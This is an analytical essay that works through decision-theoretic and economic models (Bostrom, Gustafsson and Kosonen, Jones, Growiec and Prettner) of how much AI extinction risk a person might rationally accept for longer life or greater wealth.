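With quality included, her break-even risk is 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0). She multiplies the gain in years by the gain in quality, then subtracts the inverse of the product from one. For example, living sixty years instead of forty is a gain in years of 1.5 times. If those years are also twice as good, the product is 3 and the break-even risk is 1 − 1/3, or 67%.

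| Expected years after success (40 without it) | Same quality | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 60 | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 110 | 64% | 82% | 96% |
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The rows for 60 and 1,400 years come from Bostrom. His 60-year row assumes that superintelligence helps but for some reason does not affect ageing. The other two rows apply the same rule to a lifespan that stays the same and to Amodei's lifespan of 150 years.

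Doubling the quality of life adds 50 percentage points to the threshold when she gains no years, 33 when she gains twenty, and 1.5 when she gains 1,360. Somebody who expects medicine to end ageing can therefore ignore most of the debate about how good utopia would be. Even if life afterwards were half as good as now, 1,400 years of it would be worth 700 years at today's quality, and the threshold would be 94%. If it were a tenth as good, the threshold would still be 71%.

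That last figure should make us suspicious of the rule. Under it, a woman with a good life ahead of her should accept a 70% risk of immediate death for a very long life that is barely worth living. The oyster's long life of faint pleasure raised the same doubt without a risk of death. Anyone who would refuse the gamble doesn't believe that enough poor years can always make up for good ones, and should be careful about using 1,400 years as a simple multiplier even when the years are good.

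### What the 97% does and does not claim

The 97% is the point at which a launch stops raising average remaining life, not an estimate of how dangerous AI is. Suppose a hundred people each take a 97% risk. On average, 97 die at once and the other three live another 1,400 years each, for a total of 4,200 years. If all hundred had declined, they would have lived another 4,000 years in total. Taking the risk raises the average from 40 years to 42, even though nearly everyone dies.

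The threshold depends on what a person wants to maximize. If the woman wanted only the best chance of being alive in forty years, she would compare roughly 50% without the gamble to 97% if the gamble succeeds, and the highest risk she should accept would be a little under 50%. She may understand life expectancy perfectly well and still reasonably care more about reaching old age than about a small chance of reaching the year 3400.

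Bostrom accepts much of this. When a reader took him to be calling a 97% risk acceptable, he replied that this could be highly misleading. The simple model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%, if its assumptions hold. He included it because he had seen opponents of AI claim or imply the opposite. It succeeds as a reply to them, since anyone who grants that success would end ageing can't also say that a 10% risk of extinction lowers the life expectancy of people now alive. 90% of 1,400 years is still 1,260 years.

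The simple model also leaves out the choice of launch date, pure time preference and the possibility that later years add less value than earlier ones. Bostrom includes all three in more elaborate models.

Bostrom also says that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He treats it as one part of a more complicated view, and thinks each part's implications are worth working out. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this too convenient, because it lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusion as a mere calculation while policymakers who read the paper may act on it. This criticism seems partly fair. Bostrom denies that the paper supports any particular policy, but he ends it with a slogan about how fast to develop AI, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He admitted to another reader that he has no particular talent for staying on message and that people might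 well quote him carelessly.

Haggstrom also predicts that ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000, though this is a guess rather than a survey result. If it is right, people don't choose by adding up expected years, but that wouldn't show that the calculation is wrong.

### Survival without the long life

In the simple model, a launch either kills everyone or gives everyone an expected 1,400 more years of life. But the woman could survive the launch and gain very little, because ageing might be harder to stop than expected or the treatment might go only to the rich.

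Suppose that, if she survives, she has a probability f of getting the 1,400 years and otherwise lives out her ordinary forty. Surviving is then worth f × 1,400 + (1−f) × 40 years. If f is 10%, surviving is worth 140 + 36 = 176 years, and her break-even risk is 1 − 40/176, or 77%. If f is 1%, surviving is worth 53.6 years and her break-even risk is 25%. The table gives these and a few other examples. Its last column assumes that life would be twice as good in every case where she survives.

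| Chance of the long life, given survival | Expected years, given survival | Break-even risk | Break-even risk if quality doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,400 | 97% | 99% |
| 50% | 720 | 94% | 97% |
| 10% | 176 | 77% | 89% |
| 1% | 53.6 | 25% | 63% |
| 0% | 40 | 0% | 50% |

Bostrom's conclusion holds even if she is unlikely to get a cure for ageing. With no improvement in quality of life, the threshold would fall below 50% only if f were below 3%. It is hard to be more than 97% confident that a friendly superintelligence would fail to cure ageing in time or would keep the cure from her.

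But a high threshold now depends on an unlikely outcome. If f is 10% and she takes a 77% risk, she has a 77% chance of dying at once, a 21% chance of surviving and getting nothing she didn't already have, and a 2% chance of the long life. Nearly all the gain comes from that 2%. When f is small, the quality of life also matters again, because in most cases where she survives, better years are all she could gain.

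### Who gets the treatment

One reader of the paper asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years. Among eight billion people, this would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to about 40.0005, an increase of four and a half hours. Judged by that average, the break-even risk would be about one in 80,000.

No individual's prospects match that average. A billionaire with forty years left would still have a threshold of 97%, while everyone else's would be zero unless they gained something other than extra years of life. A self-interested person has to consider her own chance of treatment, which could differ greatly between a surgeon in Geneva and a farmer in Chad. Bostrom notes that citizens of the country that leads AI development might benefit more than others, but his paper leaves aside the question of who benefits.

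Slow access does less damage than permanent exclusion. If the treatment took twenty years to reach her, and her hazard of death stayed at 2.5% a year, she would have a 61% chance of living long enough to receive it. Her expected remaining life after a successful launch would be about 865 years, and her break-even risk would be 95%. The delay would matter much more to someone who was already old.

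### What she might get without superintelligence

The forty years are also uncertain. Several readers objected that people could live longer without superintelligence, through longevity research, narrower AI tools, smarter human researchers or cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them). Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics would be a reason to wait longer for superintelligence, but said that longevity research has been slow so far. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing cryonic methods already preserve people well enough, though hardly anyone signs up.

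These alternatives raise the value of declining the gamble. If the woman had a 10% chance of getting 1,400 years from ordinary medical progress, her expected remaining life if she declined would be 176 years instead of 40. Even if a successful launch made the long life certain, her break-even risk would fall from 97% to 87%. If ordinary progress gave her a 50% chance, the break-even risk would fall to 49%.

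Her break-even risk falls further if she is unsure whether she would get the long life either with superintelligence or without it. With a 50% chance of the long life after a safe launch and a 10% chance without a launch, her break-even risk is 1 − 176/720, or 76%. If both chances were 10%, it would be zero, because superintelligence would add nothing to her chances. She therefore needs to know how much superintelligence would improve them, which she can't learn from a description of life without ageing.

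### A takeover that some people survive

Bostrom thinks that, on his assumptions, the highest tolerable probability of misalignment could plausibly be 100%, because a misaligned superintelligence might take control and still leave some or all people alive.

If the woman had a one in 35 chance of surviving a takeover and would then live for 1,400 years, a takeover would leave her with 40 expected years of life, the same as she has now. She would therefore lose nothing on average even if misalignment were certain.

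The chance of surviving a takeover raises the tolerable risk substantially only if the survivors also get the longer lives. A superintelligence that doesn't care about people might leave some of them alone without curing anything. Suppose that half of the population survived a takeover and lived out their ordinary forty years. A takeover would then give her an expected 20 years of life, and the tolerable probability of misalignment would be (1,400 − 40)/(1,400 − 20), or 98.6%, only slightly above the 97.1% for a takeover that kills everyone.

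The chance of surviving a takeover affects the threshold more when success is worth less. If a safe launch gave her only a 10% chance of the long life, the same half chance of survival would raise the threshold from 77% to 87%. A milder failure raises the threshold in both cases, but survivors might also live in conditions worse than death, which would lower it.

### Fates worse than death

Bostrom's formula requires the quality of life after the transition to be positive, so it excludes lives that are worse than being dead. One reader defended this omission by grouping extreme suffering with the considerations Bostrom sets aside as arcane, such as simulation theory and theology. Another replied that fates worse than death happen every day. The second reader seems right, because we can take torture and slavery seriously without any exotic philosophy, and medicine that could keep a happy person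 alive for centuries could do the same for a prisoner.

The reader who pressed this objection hardest worried less about an AI that hates people than about powerful people aligning a superintelligence with themselves, which might leave everyone else in servitude they could never escape. Another reader pointed out that slave owners wanted labour, which machines would supply better. This is a good reply but an incomplete one, because some people enjoy dominating others whether or not they profit from it. Nobody in the exchange had a way to estimate the probability of such servitude.

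The effect on the threshold is easier to work out. Let z be the probability of a life that is as long as the good one and as bad as the good one is good, so that it counts as −1,400 years. The woman should accept when

(1−x−z) × 1,400 − z × 1,400 > 40,

which gives x < 97.1% − 2z. Each percentage point of this risk uses up two points of the risk of death that she could otherwise accept. If z is 10%, her break-even risk of death is 77%.

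Suffering might also be more intense than anything good in the life she hopes for. If each bad year were ten times as bad as a good year is good, her break-even risk of death would be 97.1% − 11z. A 5% chance of a life of such suffering would lower it to 42%, and a 9% chance would be reason enough to decline even if the launch could not kill her. These numbers assume that she couldn't end her life. If she could do so whenever she chose, the outcome would be little worse for her than dying.

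Lengthening the good life does much less to offset this danger than to offset the danger of death. When death is the only bad outcome, a longer good life pushes the break-even risk towards 100%. But if the same medicine also lengthens the bad life, the possible loss grows along with the possible gain. With z at 10% and equal intensity, going from 1,400 years to 14,000 raises the break-even risk of death from 77% to just under 80%, and no number of years can take it past 80%. To accept a higher risk, she would need some reason to think that the bad life was less likely or less bad.

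## The view that the far future dominates a person's prospects

Bostrom's estimate of 1,400 years assumes that people no longer age but still die from accidents or infections. In "Prudential Longtermism", Gustafsson and Kosonen ask how much longer a life might last. Longtermism is the view that our acts matter mainly for their effects on the far future. The usual argument for it relies on the enormous number of people who may exist one day, so it has no force for someone who counts only people already alive. Gustafsson and Kosonen answer that some people already alive might live into the far future.

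Prudential longtermism is true of the woman if our acts affect her expected well-being mainly through what happens to her in the far future. It can be true of her but not of her father, who is less likely to live to see the technology. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that a small chance of extending life is enough, without claiming that any particular way of doing so is likely to work.

### What stopping ageing would do

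The far future here means everything after the next 100 years. On the weak version of the view, a person can expect more years of life after that point than before it. On the strong version, she can expect at least 10,000 times as many, which requires a life expectancy of about a million years. The 10,000 figure is somewhat arbitrary, but with a ratio that high she could ignore the next century in most decisions.

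Suppose medicine stops ageing and her yearly risk of death stays at 0.13%, which gives about 770 years. About 94 of them fall within the first century and 676 after it. If anti-ageing fails, she has 50 years, all in the first century. With q as the chance that it works for her, the later years outnumber the earlier ones when

676q > 94q + 50(1 − q).

This is true if q is above about 8%. At 8% she would still very probably die at an ordinary age, but more than half of her expected years would lie beyond the next century.

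That is a low threshold, though Gustafsson and Kosonen mention two facts that could make it harder to meet. Some anti-ageing treatments may have to begin very early in life, which would lower q for anyone who is already an adult. The 0.13% also excludes catastrophes. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one-in-six risk of extinction or an equally permanent disaster over the next century. Spread evenly, that is 0.18% a year, which is more than the 0.13%. If this risk were added to the 0.13% and never fell, she could expect only about 320 years, and q would have to be about 25%.

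MacLean (2024) would reject the calculation. He holds that the value of a life depends on what gives it meaning, not just on its length, so most people who reach a reasonable age would gain nothing from living longer. If he is right, even a guaranteed cure for ageing wouldn't make the weak version true. But this seems too strong, because a healthy eighty-year-old who is halfway through writing a book could gain from living long enough to finish it.

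Stopping ageing would fall far short of what the strong version requires. Even if it were certain to work, she could expect only about seven times as many years after the first century as within it. For the strong version to hold, her risk of death would have to fall to one in a million a year, about 1,300 times lower than that of a thirty-year-old American.

Cryonics has the same limit. Even if later medicine could revive a frozen brain, a fire could destroy it afterwards, and the strong version would also require that risk to stay below one in a million a year. Gustafsson and Kosonen therefore value both methods partly as ways to stay alive until something better exists.

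### One very long simulation

The better thing they have in mind is uploading, which means scanning a person's brain and simulating it on a computer. This would benefit the woman only if the simulation were conscious and her relation to it preserved what matters in survival. Philosophers dispute both conditions. If we grant them, the simulation could run for as long as civilisation lasts and somebody wants to keep it going.

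But the simulation would change. Each year she will remember most of the year before, so a chain of memories can connect her to someone who remembers nothing about her. Gustafsson and Kosonen measure her connection to a later self by multiplying the strengths of the links in the chain. If she keeps 99% of her psychology from each year to the next, her connection to herself in ten years is 0.99^10, or 90%, and her connection to the simulation in a century is 37%. They weight each year's well-being by the strength of this connection, so a good year a century from now counts 37% as much as a good year now.

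If w is the share kept each year, an endless simulation is worth w + w² + w³ + … = w/(1 − w) years. The table shows this total for several values of w. Its last column compares the endless simulation with forty ordinary years, assuming that quality of life is the same and links weaken at the same rate in both. The break-even risk is then w^40.

| Psychology kept each year | Value of an endless simulation, in years | Share of that value after the first century | Break-even risk |
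|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 0.6% | 13% |
| 99% | 99 | 37% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 90% | 96% |
| 99.9999% | about 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.996% |

The weak version requires her to keep about 99.3% of her psychology each year. The strong version requires 99.9999%, so she could lose at most one part in a million each year. Ordinary forgetting, such as no longer remembering a lunch from a year ago, probably exceeds that.

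A computer could in principle store all of a simulated person's memories, but Gustafsson and Kosonen doubt that she would want to keep them all. Each year's self has a selfish reason to want next year's self to remember her, but no such reason to want earlier selves remembered, because her own interests lie in the future. Old memories also take up space that she could use for new knowledge. A single simulation is therefore unlikely to reach the strong version, however long it runs.

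The far future could still dominate a person's prospects if her life kept improving faster than her psychological links to her future self weakened. If she lost 1% of her psychology each year, a 2% annual rise in well-being would be enough, since 1.02 × 0.99 is slightly more than 1. But after a thousand years at that rate, each year would have to be about 400 million times as good as the first. Even the most hopeful arguments about utopia give little support for an improvement that large.

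### Many copies

A computer that can run one simulation of the woman can probably run a thousand. Whether the extra copies are good for her depends on how we combine the well-being of people who all continue her life. On the total view, we add up their well-being, weighted by the strength of their links to her. On the average view, we treat a split as a lottery in which she has an equal chance of becoming each copy.

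Gustafsson and Kosonen compare three outcomes in which every year is equally good and the links are equally strong.

| First copy | Second copy | Total view | Average view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | none | 4 | 4 |
| 4 years | 1 year | 5 | 2.5 |
| 3 years | 3 years | 6 | 3 |

They argue that adding a second copy who lives for one good year can't make things worse for her, because the first copy still continues her life for four years, exactly as before. Changing this to three years each takes one year from the first copy and gives two to the second, which is an improvement if she has the same stake in both. So two copies with three years each must be better for her than one with four, as the total view implies.

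The argument depends mostly on its first step, which Gustafsson and Kosonen (2022) defend in *Do Lefty and Righty Matter More Than Lefty Alone?* with a case from Derek Parfit. Surgeons divide your brain and transplant the halves into two bodies, and the resulting people are called Lefty and Righty. If only Lefty's transplant works, you have plausibly survived with half a brain, which is better for you than death. If Righty's works too, your link to Lefty is unchanged, so it should be worth as much as before. Your link to Righty should be worth having for the same reason. So forty years of life for Lefty and twenty for Righty is at least as good for you as forty for Lefty alone, and forty for each is better still.

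Someone could object that part of what she values in survival is being the only one who survives as her. Jacob Ross argues that cases like this clash with basic everyday ethical thinking. Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, rejects that argument and considers the possibility that two people shared the body all along.

The average view is awkward too, because it can imply that the woman should prefer one extra copy whose life is worse than nothing to two extra copies whose lives are worth living. Suppose she already has one copy with a well-being of 13. Adding two copies with a well-being of 1 gives an average of 5, while adding one copy with a well-being of −1 gives an average of 6.

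The total view has an uncomfortable result of its own, which is that enough barely good lives can be better for a person than fewer very good ones. A thousand copies of her who each live a century at level 10 have a total of a million. A billion copies who each live a century at level 0.0001 have a total of ten million, so the total view ranks the second outcome as better for her, though each of those lives is barely worth living. The view also implies that she should prefer a large enough crowd of happy people who hardly remember her to a few equally happy copies who remember everything. Gustafsson and Kosonen accept both conclusions because the argument for the total view leads to them.

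She doesn't have to follow them that far. As they point out in their paper on Lefty and Righty, a second good successor can be better for her without the value of successors simply adding up. For example, she could hold that no number of mediocre lives is worth as much to her as one excellent life. This position would still rule out the average view, but it would also weaken the case for expecting her gains to keep growing with the number of copies.

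If the values do add up, copying could keep the weighted total growing, which a single simulation couldn't do. Each copy has the same selfish reason to make more copies. If their number grew by 2% a year and each kept 99% of the previous year's psychology, the weighted total would grow by about 1% a year for as long as there were computers to run them. The copies would compete for those computers, but they might avoid this by merging as well as splitting. Parfit imagined beings who divide every spring and merge every autumn, and who would therefore share most of their interests.

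A stored scan would be of limited use. Gustafsson and Kosonen think that what matters in survival runs forward in time, so a copy made from January's scan would continue the woman as she was in January but do nothing for her as she is in June. If computers can't be conscious, a scan might instead guide the building of a new human body and brain, and the same reasoning would apply to that copy.

The strong version could be true even if uploading probably fails. For someone with fifty ordinary years ahead, it requires 500,000 expected years beyond the first century. If uploading has a one in a thousand chance of working for her, success would have to provide 500 million years. Five million copies living for a century each could provide that many, if each had a full-strength link to her.

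She must also be unsure whether the total view is correct. Gustafsson and Kosonen would have her weight each view by how likely she thinks it is, so even a small credence in the total view can count for a lot. But they concede that the two views have no common unit, the same problem she faced with theories of well-being.

### When tiny chances decide everything

If a one in a thousand chance can dominate the woman's prospects, so can a one in a billion chance of a large enough prize. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate this in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* with a dying man who receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years, then keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks worth making, but after 50,000 of them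 the man has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting 10^50,000 years, and he dies that night.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already posed a similar puzzle in *The Lifespan Dilemma*. One trade in it costs a penny and lowers the chance of survival from 80% to 79.99992%, in return for an incomparably longer life. *Lifespan Dilemma*, by steven0461 and Yudkowsky, traces the puzzle to an argument by Wei Dai.

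Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. On a reckless theory, it is right to give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. On a timid theory, it is sometimes right to refuse an arbitrarily large gain because of a very slight increase in risk. On a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

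Gustafsson and Kosonen reply that people who refuse to maximise expected value expose themselves to money pumps. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives the basic example of someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. He starts with A, trades it for C, and then trades C for B. He then pays a small sum to trade B for A, so he has A again but less money.

People who ignore small chances can avoid circular preferences like these. But *Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen 2024) shows that rounding small probabilities down to zero also makes a person exploitable, because it breaks some of the other rules of expected utility theory. Beckstead and Thomas add that the result depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is far too large to ignore, but we could divide it into billions of slightly different lives, each with a negligible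 probability.

The reply shows that ignoring small chances has a drawback, but so does maximising the expected number of years. The devil's customer follows that rule at every step and loses the only year he was sure of. The woman might reasonably prefer the risk of a money pump if her trades could be worth a penny each. She could also keep expected utility theory and put an upper limit on the value of a life, which would make her timid instead of reckless.

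The weak version avoids most of this trouble, since nobody proposes to ignore an 8% chance. The strong version is more vulnerable to it, and how vulnerable depends on the probability that uploading and copying will work for her, which nobody has a good way to estimate.

Gustafsson and Kosonen discuss one argument that very long lives are less likely than they seem. If the woman were going to live for a million years, it would be surprising for her to be in her first hundred. Suppose she starts with a 10% credence in a million-year life and 90% in a hundred-year one. She is certain to be in her first century if her life is short, but has only a one in 10,000 chance of being in it if her life is long, so her credence in the long life should fall to about one in 90,000. The long life then adds only about eleven years to her life expectancy. A billion-year life with the same starting credence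 would also add about eleven, because it would be a thousand times longer but end up about a thousand times less probable.

They don't claim to have refuted this, and they think the standard replies to similar arguments about humanity's future work less well here. Still, a five-year-old who reasoned the same way would expect to die soon and would nearly always be wrong. The child could correct the mistake by finding out how long other people live. The woman can't do that for uploads, so the argument is a reason to doubt the strong version but doesn't disprove it.

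### More risk from AI, less from driving

Most decisions about a very long life can wait. The woman doesn't have to decide now what work to do at age 900, and she will know much more about whether she needs to work when she is older. But she has to stay alive from now until the technology arrives, which gives her a reason to avoid risk. The technology also has to arrive during her lifetime, which gives her a reason to accept some risk to get it sooner.

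Gustafsson and Kosonen would put more money into life extension so that the technology arrives sooner. They also say that prudential longtermism favors taking more existential risk with AI than ordinary longtermism does, because fast progress in AI plausibly improves the chance of extending life in time. For an ordinary longtermist, who also counts future people, the loss is comparatively small if those alive now die before the technology arrives. For the woman, dying of old age before it arrives is as bad as dying in the catastrophe, except that she gets some ordinary years first.

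The prospect of such a future also makes an early death from any other cause a greater loss. *How much should we value life?* (Zerner, 2021) applies this reasoning to driving and restaurant meals. Zerner, a web programmer who disclaims any expertise in the subject, assumes a 90% chance of living until superintelligence arrives, a 60% chance that the result is good, and, if it is, 100,000 further years of life worth $500,000 each. These assumptions make his life worth $27 billion, compared with the usual figure of about $10 million.

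He lowers the two chances to 60% and 40% to account for other catastrophes and the difficulty of alignment, which gives $12 billion. A 30% chance that cryonics would rescue him after an early death reduces the loss to $8.4 billion, and he settles on $10 billion as a round number. His most pessimistic assumptions (10% for each chance, and 10,000 years worth $1 million each) still give $100 million.

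American roads have about one death for every 100 million vehicle miles. If a life is worth $10 billion, the risk of driving a mile costs $100. Zerner's post gives $10 because of a division error. He guesses that a careful driver takes a quarter of the average risk. For the meal, he uses a 0.004% chance that a vaccinated thirty-year-old who caught Covid would die of it, and the infection rate where he lived in 2021.

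| Value of a life | Average driver, per mile | Careful driver, per mile | Indoor restaurant meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0.10 | $0.025 | $0.40 |
| $100 million | $1 | $0.25 | $4 |
| $10 billion | $100 | $25 | $400 |

Zerner already thought $10 a mile was too much for almost any trip. With the division corrected, a careful driver's ten-mile trip would cost $250.

The dollar figures exaggerate how much he should change his behaviour. The value of about $10 million per life comes from what people with ordinary incomes spend to avoid small risks. A life a thousand times longer doesn't come with a thousand times the income, and someone who paid $250 each time to avoid a ten-mile drive would soon run out of money for food and medicine.

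Time is a better measure, because the trip reduces her expected lifespan. Ten miles at the average risk carries a one in ten million chance of death. If she has forty years left, she loses about two minutes of expected life. If she has 1,400 years, she loses about 75 minutes, which she might well accept for dinner with a friend. Zerner's revised assumptions give a 24% chance of 100,000 years, or 24,000 expected years, and she then loses 21 hours.

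The assumed length of the long life therefore matters much more for road risks than for the gamble on superintelligence. Raising it from 1,400 years to 24,000 increases her break-even risk only from 97.1% to 99.8%, but it makes the expected loss from every small risk seventeen times as large. One of Zerner's readers objected that the result depends almost entirely on the number of years he assumes, and that he had ignored how much less people care about the distant future. Zerner agreed that this might be the crux.

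Staying at home has drawbacks too. In *Summary*, a short account of Beckstead and Thomas's paper, Francis calls it unreasonably timid to run out of food for fear of being killed by a car on the way to the shops. Even someone who cared only about living as long as possible would need to eat, exercise and see a doctor. She could take the train or drive more slowly, which would give her much of the safety of staying at home while giving up far less.

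The woman can consistently accept a large risk from AI and refuse a tiny one from a car, because the launch is her chance at the long life and a fatal crash beforehand would deprive her of it. Suppose she expects a launch soon, with a 50% risk of death and 1,400 years of life if she survives. By the break-even rule, she should welcome it. Until then she has 700 expected years to protect, so a one-in-a-million risk of death shortens her expected life by about six hours, compared with 21 minutes if she had only her ordinary forty years. If the launch carried a 97% risk, she would have 42 expected years to protect and could drive about as freely as people do now.

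## The view that the gain runs out, so only small risks are worth taking

Most of the thresholds so far have been high because a gain ten times as large counted as ten times as good. Economists rarely assume this about money, since a second car adds less to someone's life than the first. If everything AI could give the woman works the same way, her present life may already hold most of the good she could ever get, and she would be risking it for a small gain.

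### The price of a year of life

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much risk of extinction society should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. In his first model, everyone gets the same gain and runs the same risk, so the size of the population cancels out and the answer also applies to one self-interested person.

Comparing the gain with the risk requires valuing a year of life in terms of consumption. A typical estimate puts the value of a forty-year-old American's life at $10 million, or $250,000 for each of about forty remaining years. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. The ratio is above one because people value most of what they buy at more than it costs them. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that, on the same valuation,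 avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head.

Suppose each year an AI runs raises the woman's consumption by 10% in every later year, but carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. Each year of her life is worth six years' consumption to her, so a 1% chance of losing the later years is an expected loss of 6% of consumption in each of them. This is less than the 10% gain, so she should let the AI run. As she gets richer, though, each year of her life becomes worth more relative to her consumption, and she should stop the AI once a year is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain. If the yearly risk were 2%, the expected loss would be 12% from the start, so she should never turn it on.

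How soon she reaches the stopping point depends on how fast extra spending loses its value. Economists measure this with a curvature parameter. With a curvature of 1, called log utility, doubling her consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. With a curvature of 2, doubling cuts that value to a quarter, and with 3, to an eighth.

With log utility, her consumption has to rise 55-fold before a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. That takes forty years at 10% growth, by which time the yearly risks add up to a one-in-three chance of extinction. For comparison, American income per head has risen about 18-fold since 1870. With a curvature of 2, she should stop after four and a half years, when she is 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. With a curvature of 3, she should stop after about two and a half years, at a total risk of 2%.

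These are the best stopping points, and her break-even risks are higher. For example, Jones's formulas imply that running the AI would leave her better off than never starting as long as the total risk stayed below 61% with log utility, or 9.5% with a curvature of 2.

Faster growth widens the gap between the risk worth accepting under log utility and under a curvature of 2. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024), a summary and extension of Jones's paper, considers an AI that delivers 30% growth a year, instead of 10%, at the same 1% annual risk. A decision-maker should run it until a year of life is worth thirty years' consumption. With log utility, she should run it for eighty years and accept a total risk of 55%. With a curvature of 2, tripling the growth rate raises the total risk she should accept only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

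### A ceiling on what money can buy

The difference arises because consumption can raise the value of a life without limit only when curvature is 1 or less. With a curvature of 2, Jones's formula for the value of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. At c = 1 the value is 6, which matches the six years' consumption that a year of life is worth. Doubling consumption raises the value to 6.5 and multiplying it by a hundred raises the value to 6.99, but it never reaches 7.

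The table applies his formulas to a one-off gamble between immediate death and higher consumption, with no change in lifespan. The break-even risks in the last column are worked examples.

| Curvature | Score today | Score if twice as rich | Score if 55 times as rich | Ceiling | Break-even risk for unlimited riches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.69 | 10 | none | approaches 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.98 | 7 | 14% |
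| 3 | 6 | 6.38 | 6.50 | 6.5 | 8% |

The 14% is 1 − 6/7, because the woman already has six-sevenths of the most that consumption can give her. She should never risk more than a seventh of her chance of survival to get the rest. More generally, when value has a ceiling, no prize can justify a risk greater than the share of the ceiling that a person doesn't yet have.

The 14% is still too high, because it is based on her staying at 6 if she declined. In Jones's second model, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI, so she would get closer to the ceiling anyway. With a 1% yearly risk of death and a 1% rate of time preference, her average score without AI is 6.5, and the break-even risk for unlimited riches falls to 1 − 6.5/7, or about 7%. Houlden adds ordinary growth to the first model and gets a similar result. In the case where growth mattered most, the best length of time to run the AI fell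 from 37 years to 15.

Jones notes that poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. For example, if we ignore ordinary growth and use a curvature of 2, someone who consumes $20,000 a year scores 5 and has a break-even risk of 29% in exchange for unlimited riches. Someone who consumes $80,000 scores 6.5 and has a break-even risk of 7%.

But the same formula gives a score of zero at about $5,700 a year, or about $11,000 with a curvature of 3, and a negative score below that. Billions of people live on less, and it would be absurd to conclude that they would be better off dead. Jones fitted the curve to the average American, and it fails at low incomes, where we could check it against real lives. So there is reason not to put much weight on the exact score it gives for an infinite income, which we can't check.

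The ceiling also applies only to consumption. Infinite riches would make the woman's life 1.17 (7/6) times as good, which is close to the 1.1 that Amodei's cures would give a healthy person. Both figures seem reasonable for a life with the same mind and the same kinds of pleasure. An ape's enjoyment of bananas would level off too, but we could learn nothing from that about the value of becoming human. Someone who expects a sublime utopia can therefore accept everything Jones says about money and still hope for a much larger gain.

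### A threshold below one per cent

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far lower threshold with similar tools. Their planner chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and an AI takeover that leads either to much faster growth or to immediate extinction. In their main case, growth rises to 30%, the planner discounts the future by 3% a year, and curvature is 1.5. The planner should then accept the takeover only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28%. That limit falls to about one in 90,000 with a curvature of 2 and rises to 45% with log utility.

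Growiec and Prettner prefer a curvature above 1 because that is what most studies of individual behaviour find. They also warn that the way people spread their spending over time may not be a good guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept, and they call the question uncharted territory.

The curvature accounts for only part of the difference from Jones. With a curvature of 1.5 and the same growth and discount rates, Jones's method still gives a threshold of 16%, more than fifty times as high as Growiec and Prettner's. Most of the difference comes from the value assumed for present life in each model. Growiec and Prettner give life a value of zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and they measure consumption in multiples of that minimum. Their thresholds imply that people start out consuming about 47,000 times the minimum. At that level, present life already has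 99.5% of the value that consumption could ever give it, and a year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's model.

Ordinary people are unlikely to consume 47,000 times what they need to stay alive. If the figure were 50 times, the same formula would give a threshold of about 9%. The 0.28% threshold is therefore much weaker evidence than Jones's 5% or 7% that only small risks are worth taking for riches.

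### Why extra years escape the ceiling

Jones's results change sharply when AI also makes people live longer. He supposes AI halves the yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives his thresholds.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and doubled life expectancy | Infinite consumption and doubled life expectancy |
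|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With a curvature of 2 or 3, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by at most a couple of percentage points, while doubling life expectancy raises it by about 25. In *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones calls the increase from longer life the surprise in his results.

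This is because money can only improve a year, and each year's score is already near the ceiling, while a longer life adds more years, each with a full score. Jones says that lower mortality and extinction risk are in the same units, because medicine adds years and extinction takes them away. If an AI cut the woman's ordinary risk of death from 1% a year to 0.5% and added a 0.4% yearly risk of extinction, her total risk would fall to about 0.9% a year. If she thinks only of herself, she can simply add the two risks, because dying in an extinction is no worse for her than dying of ordinary causes.

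Jones's planner also benefits from lower mortality because it increases the population. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) varies how the planner values population and gets thresholds from 8% to 52%. This doesn't affect the woman, who gains from the medicine only if it keeps her alive. Jones's formula gives her the same 29% if we read his 1% discount rate as her own time preference.

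If she had no time preference, she would accept less risk for greater wealth but more for a longer life, because she would lose more by dying but would also give full weight to the years between 100 and 200. In a worked example with a curvature of 2, the risk threshold is 5% for infinite consumption alone and 52% if life expectancy also doubles.

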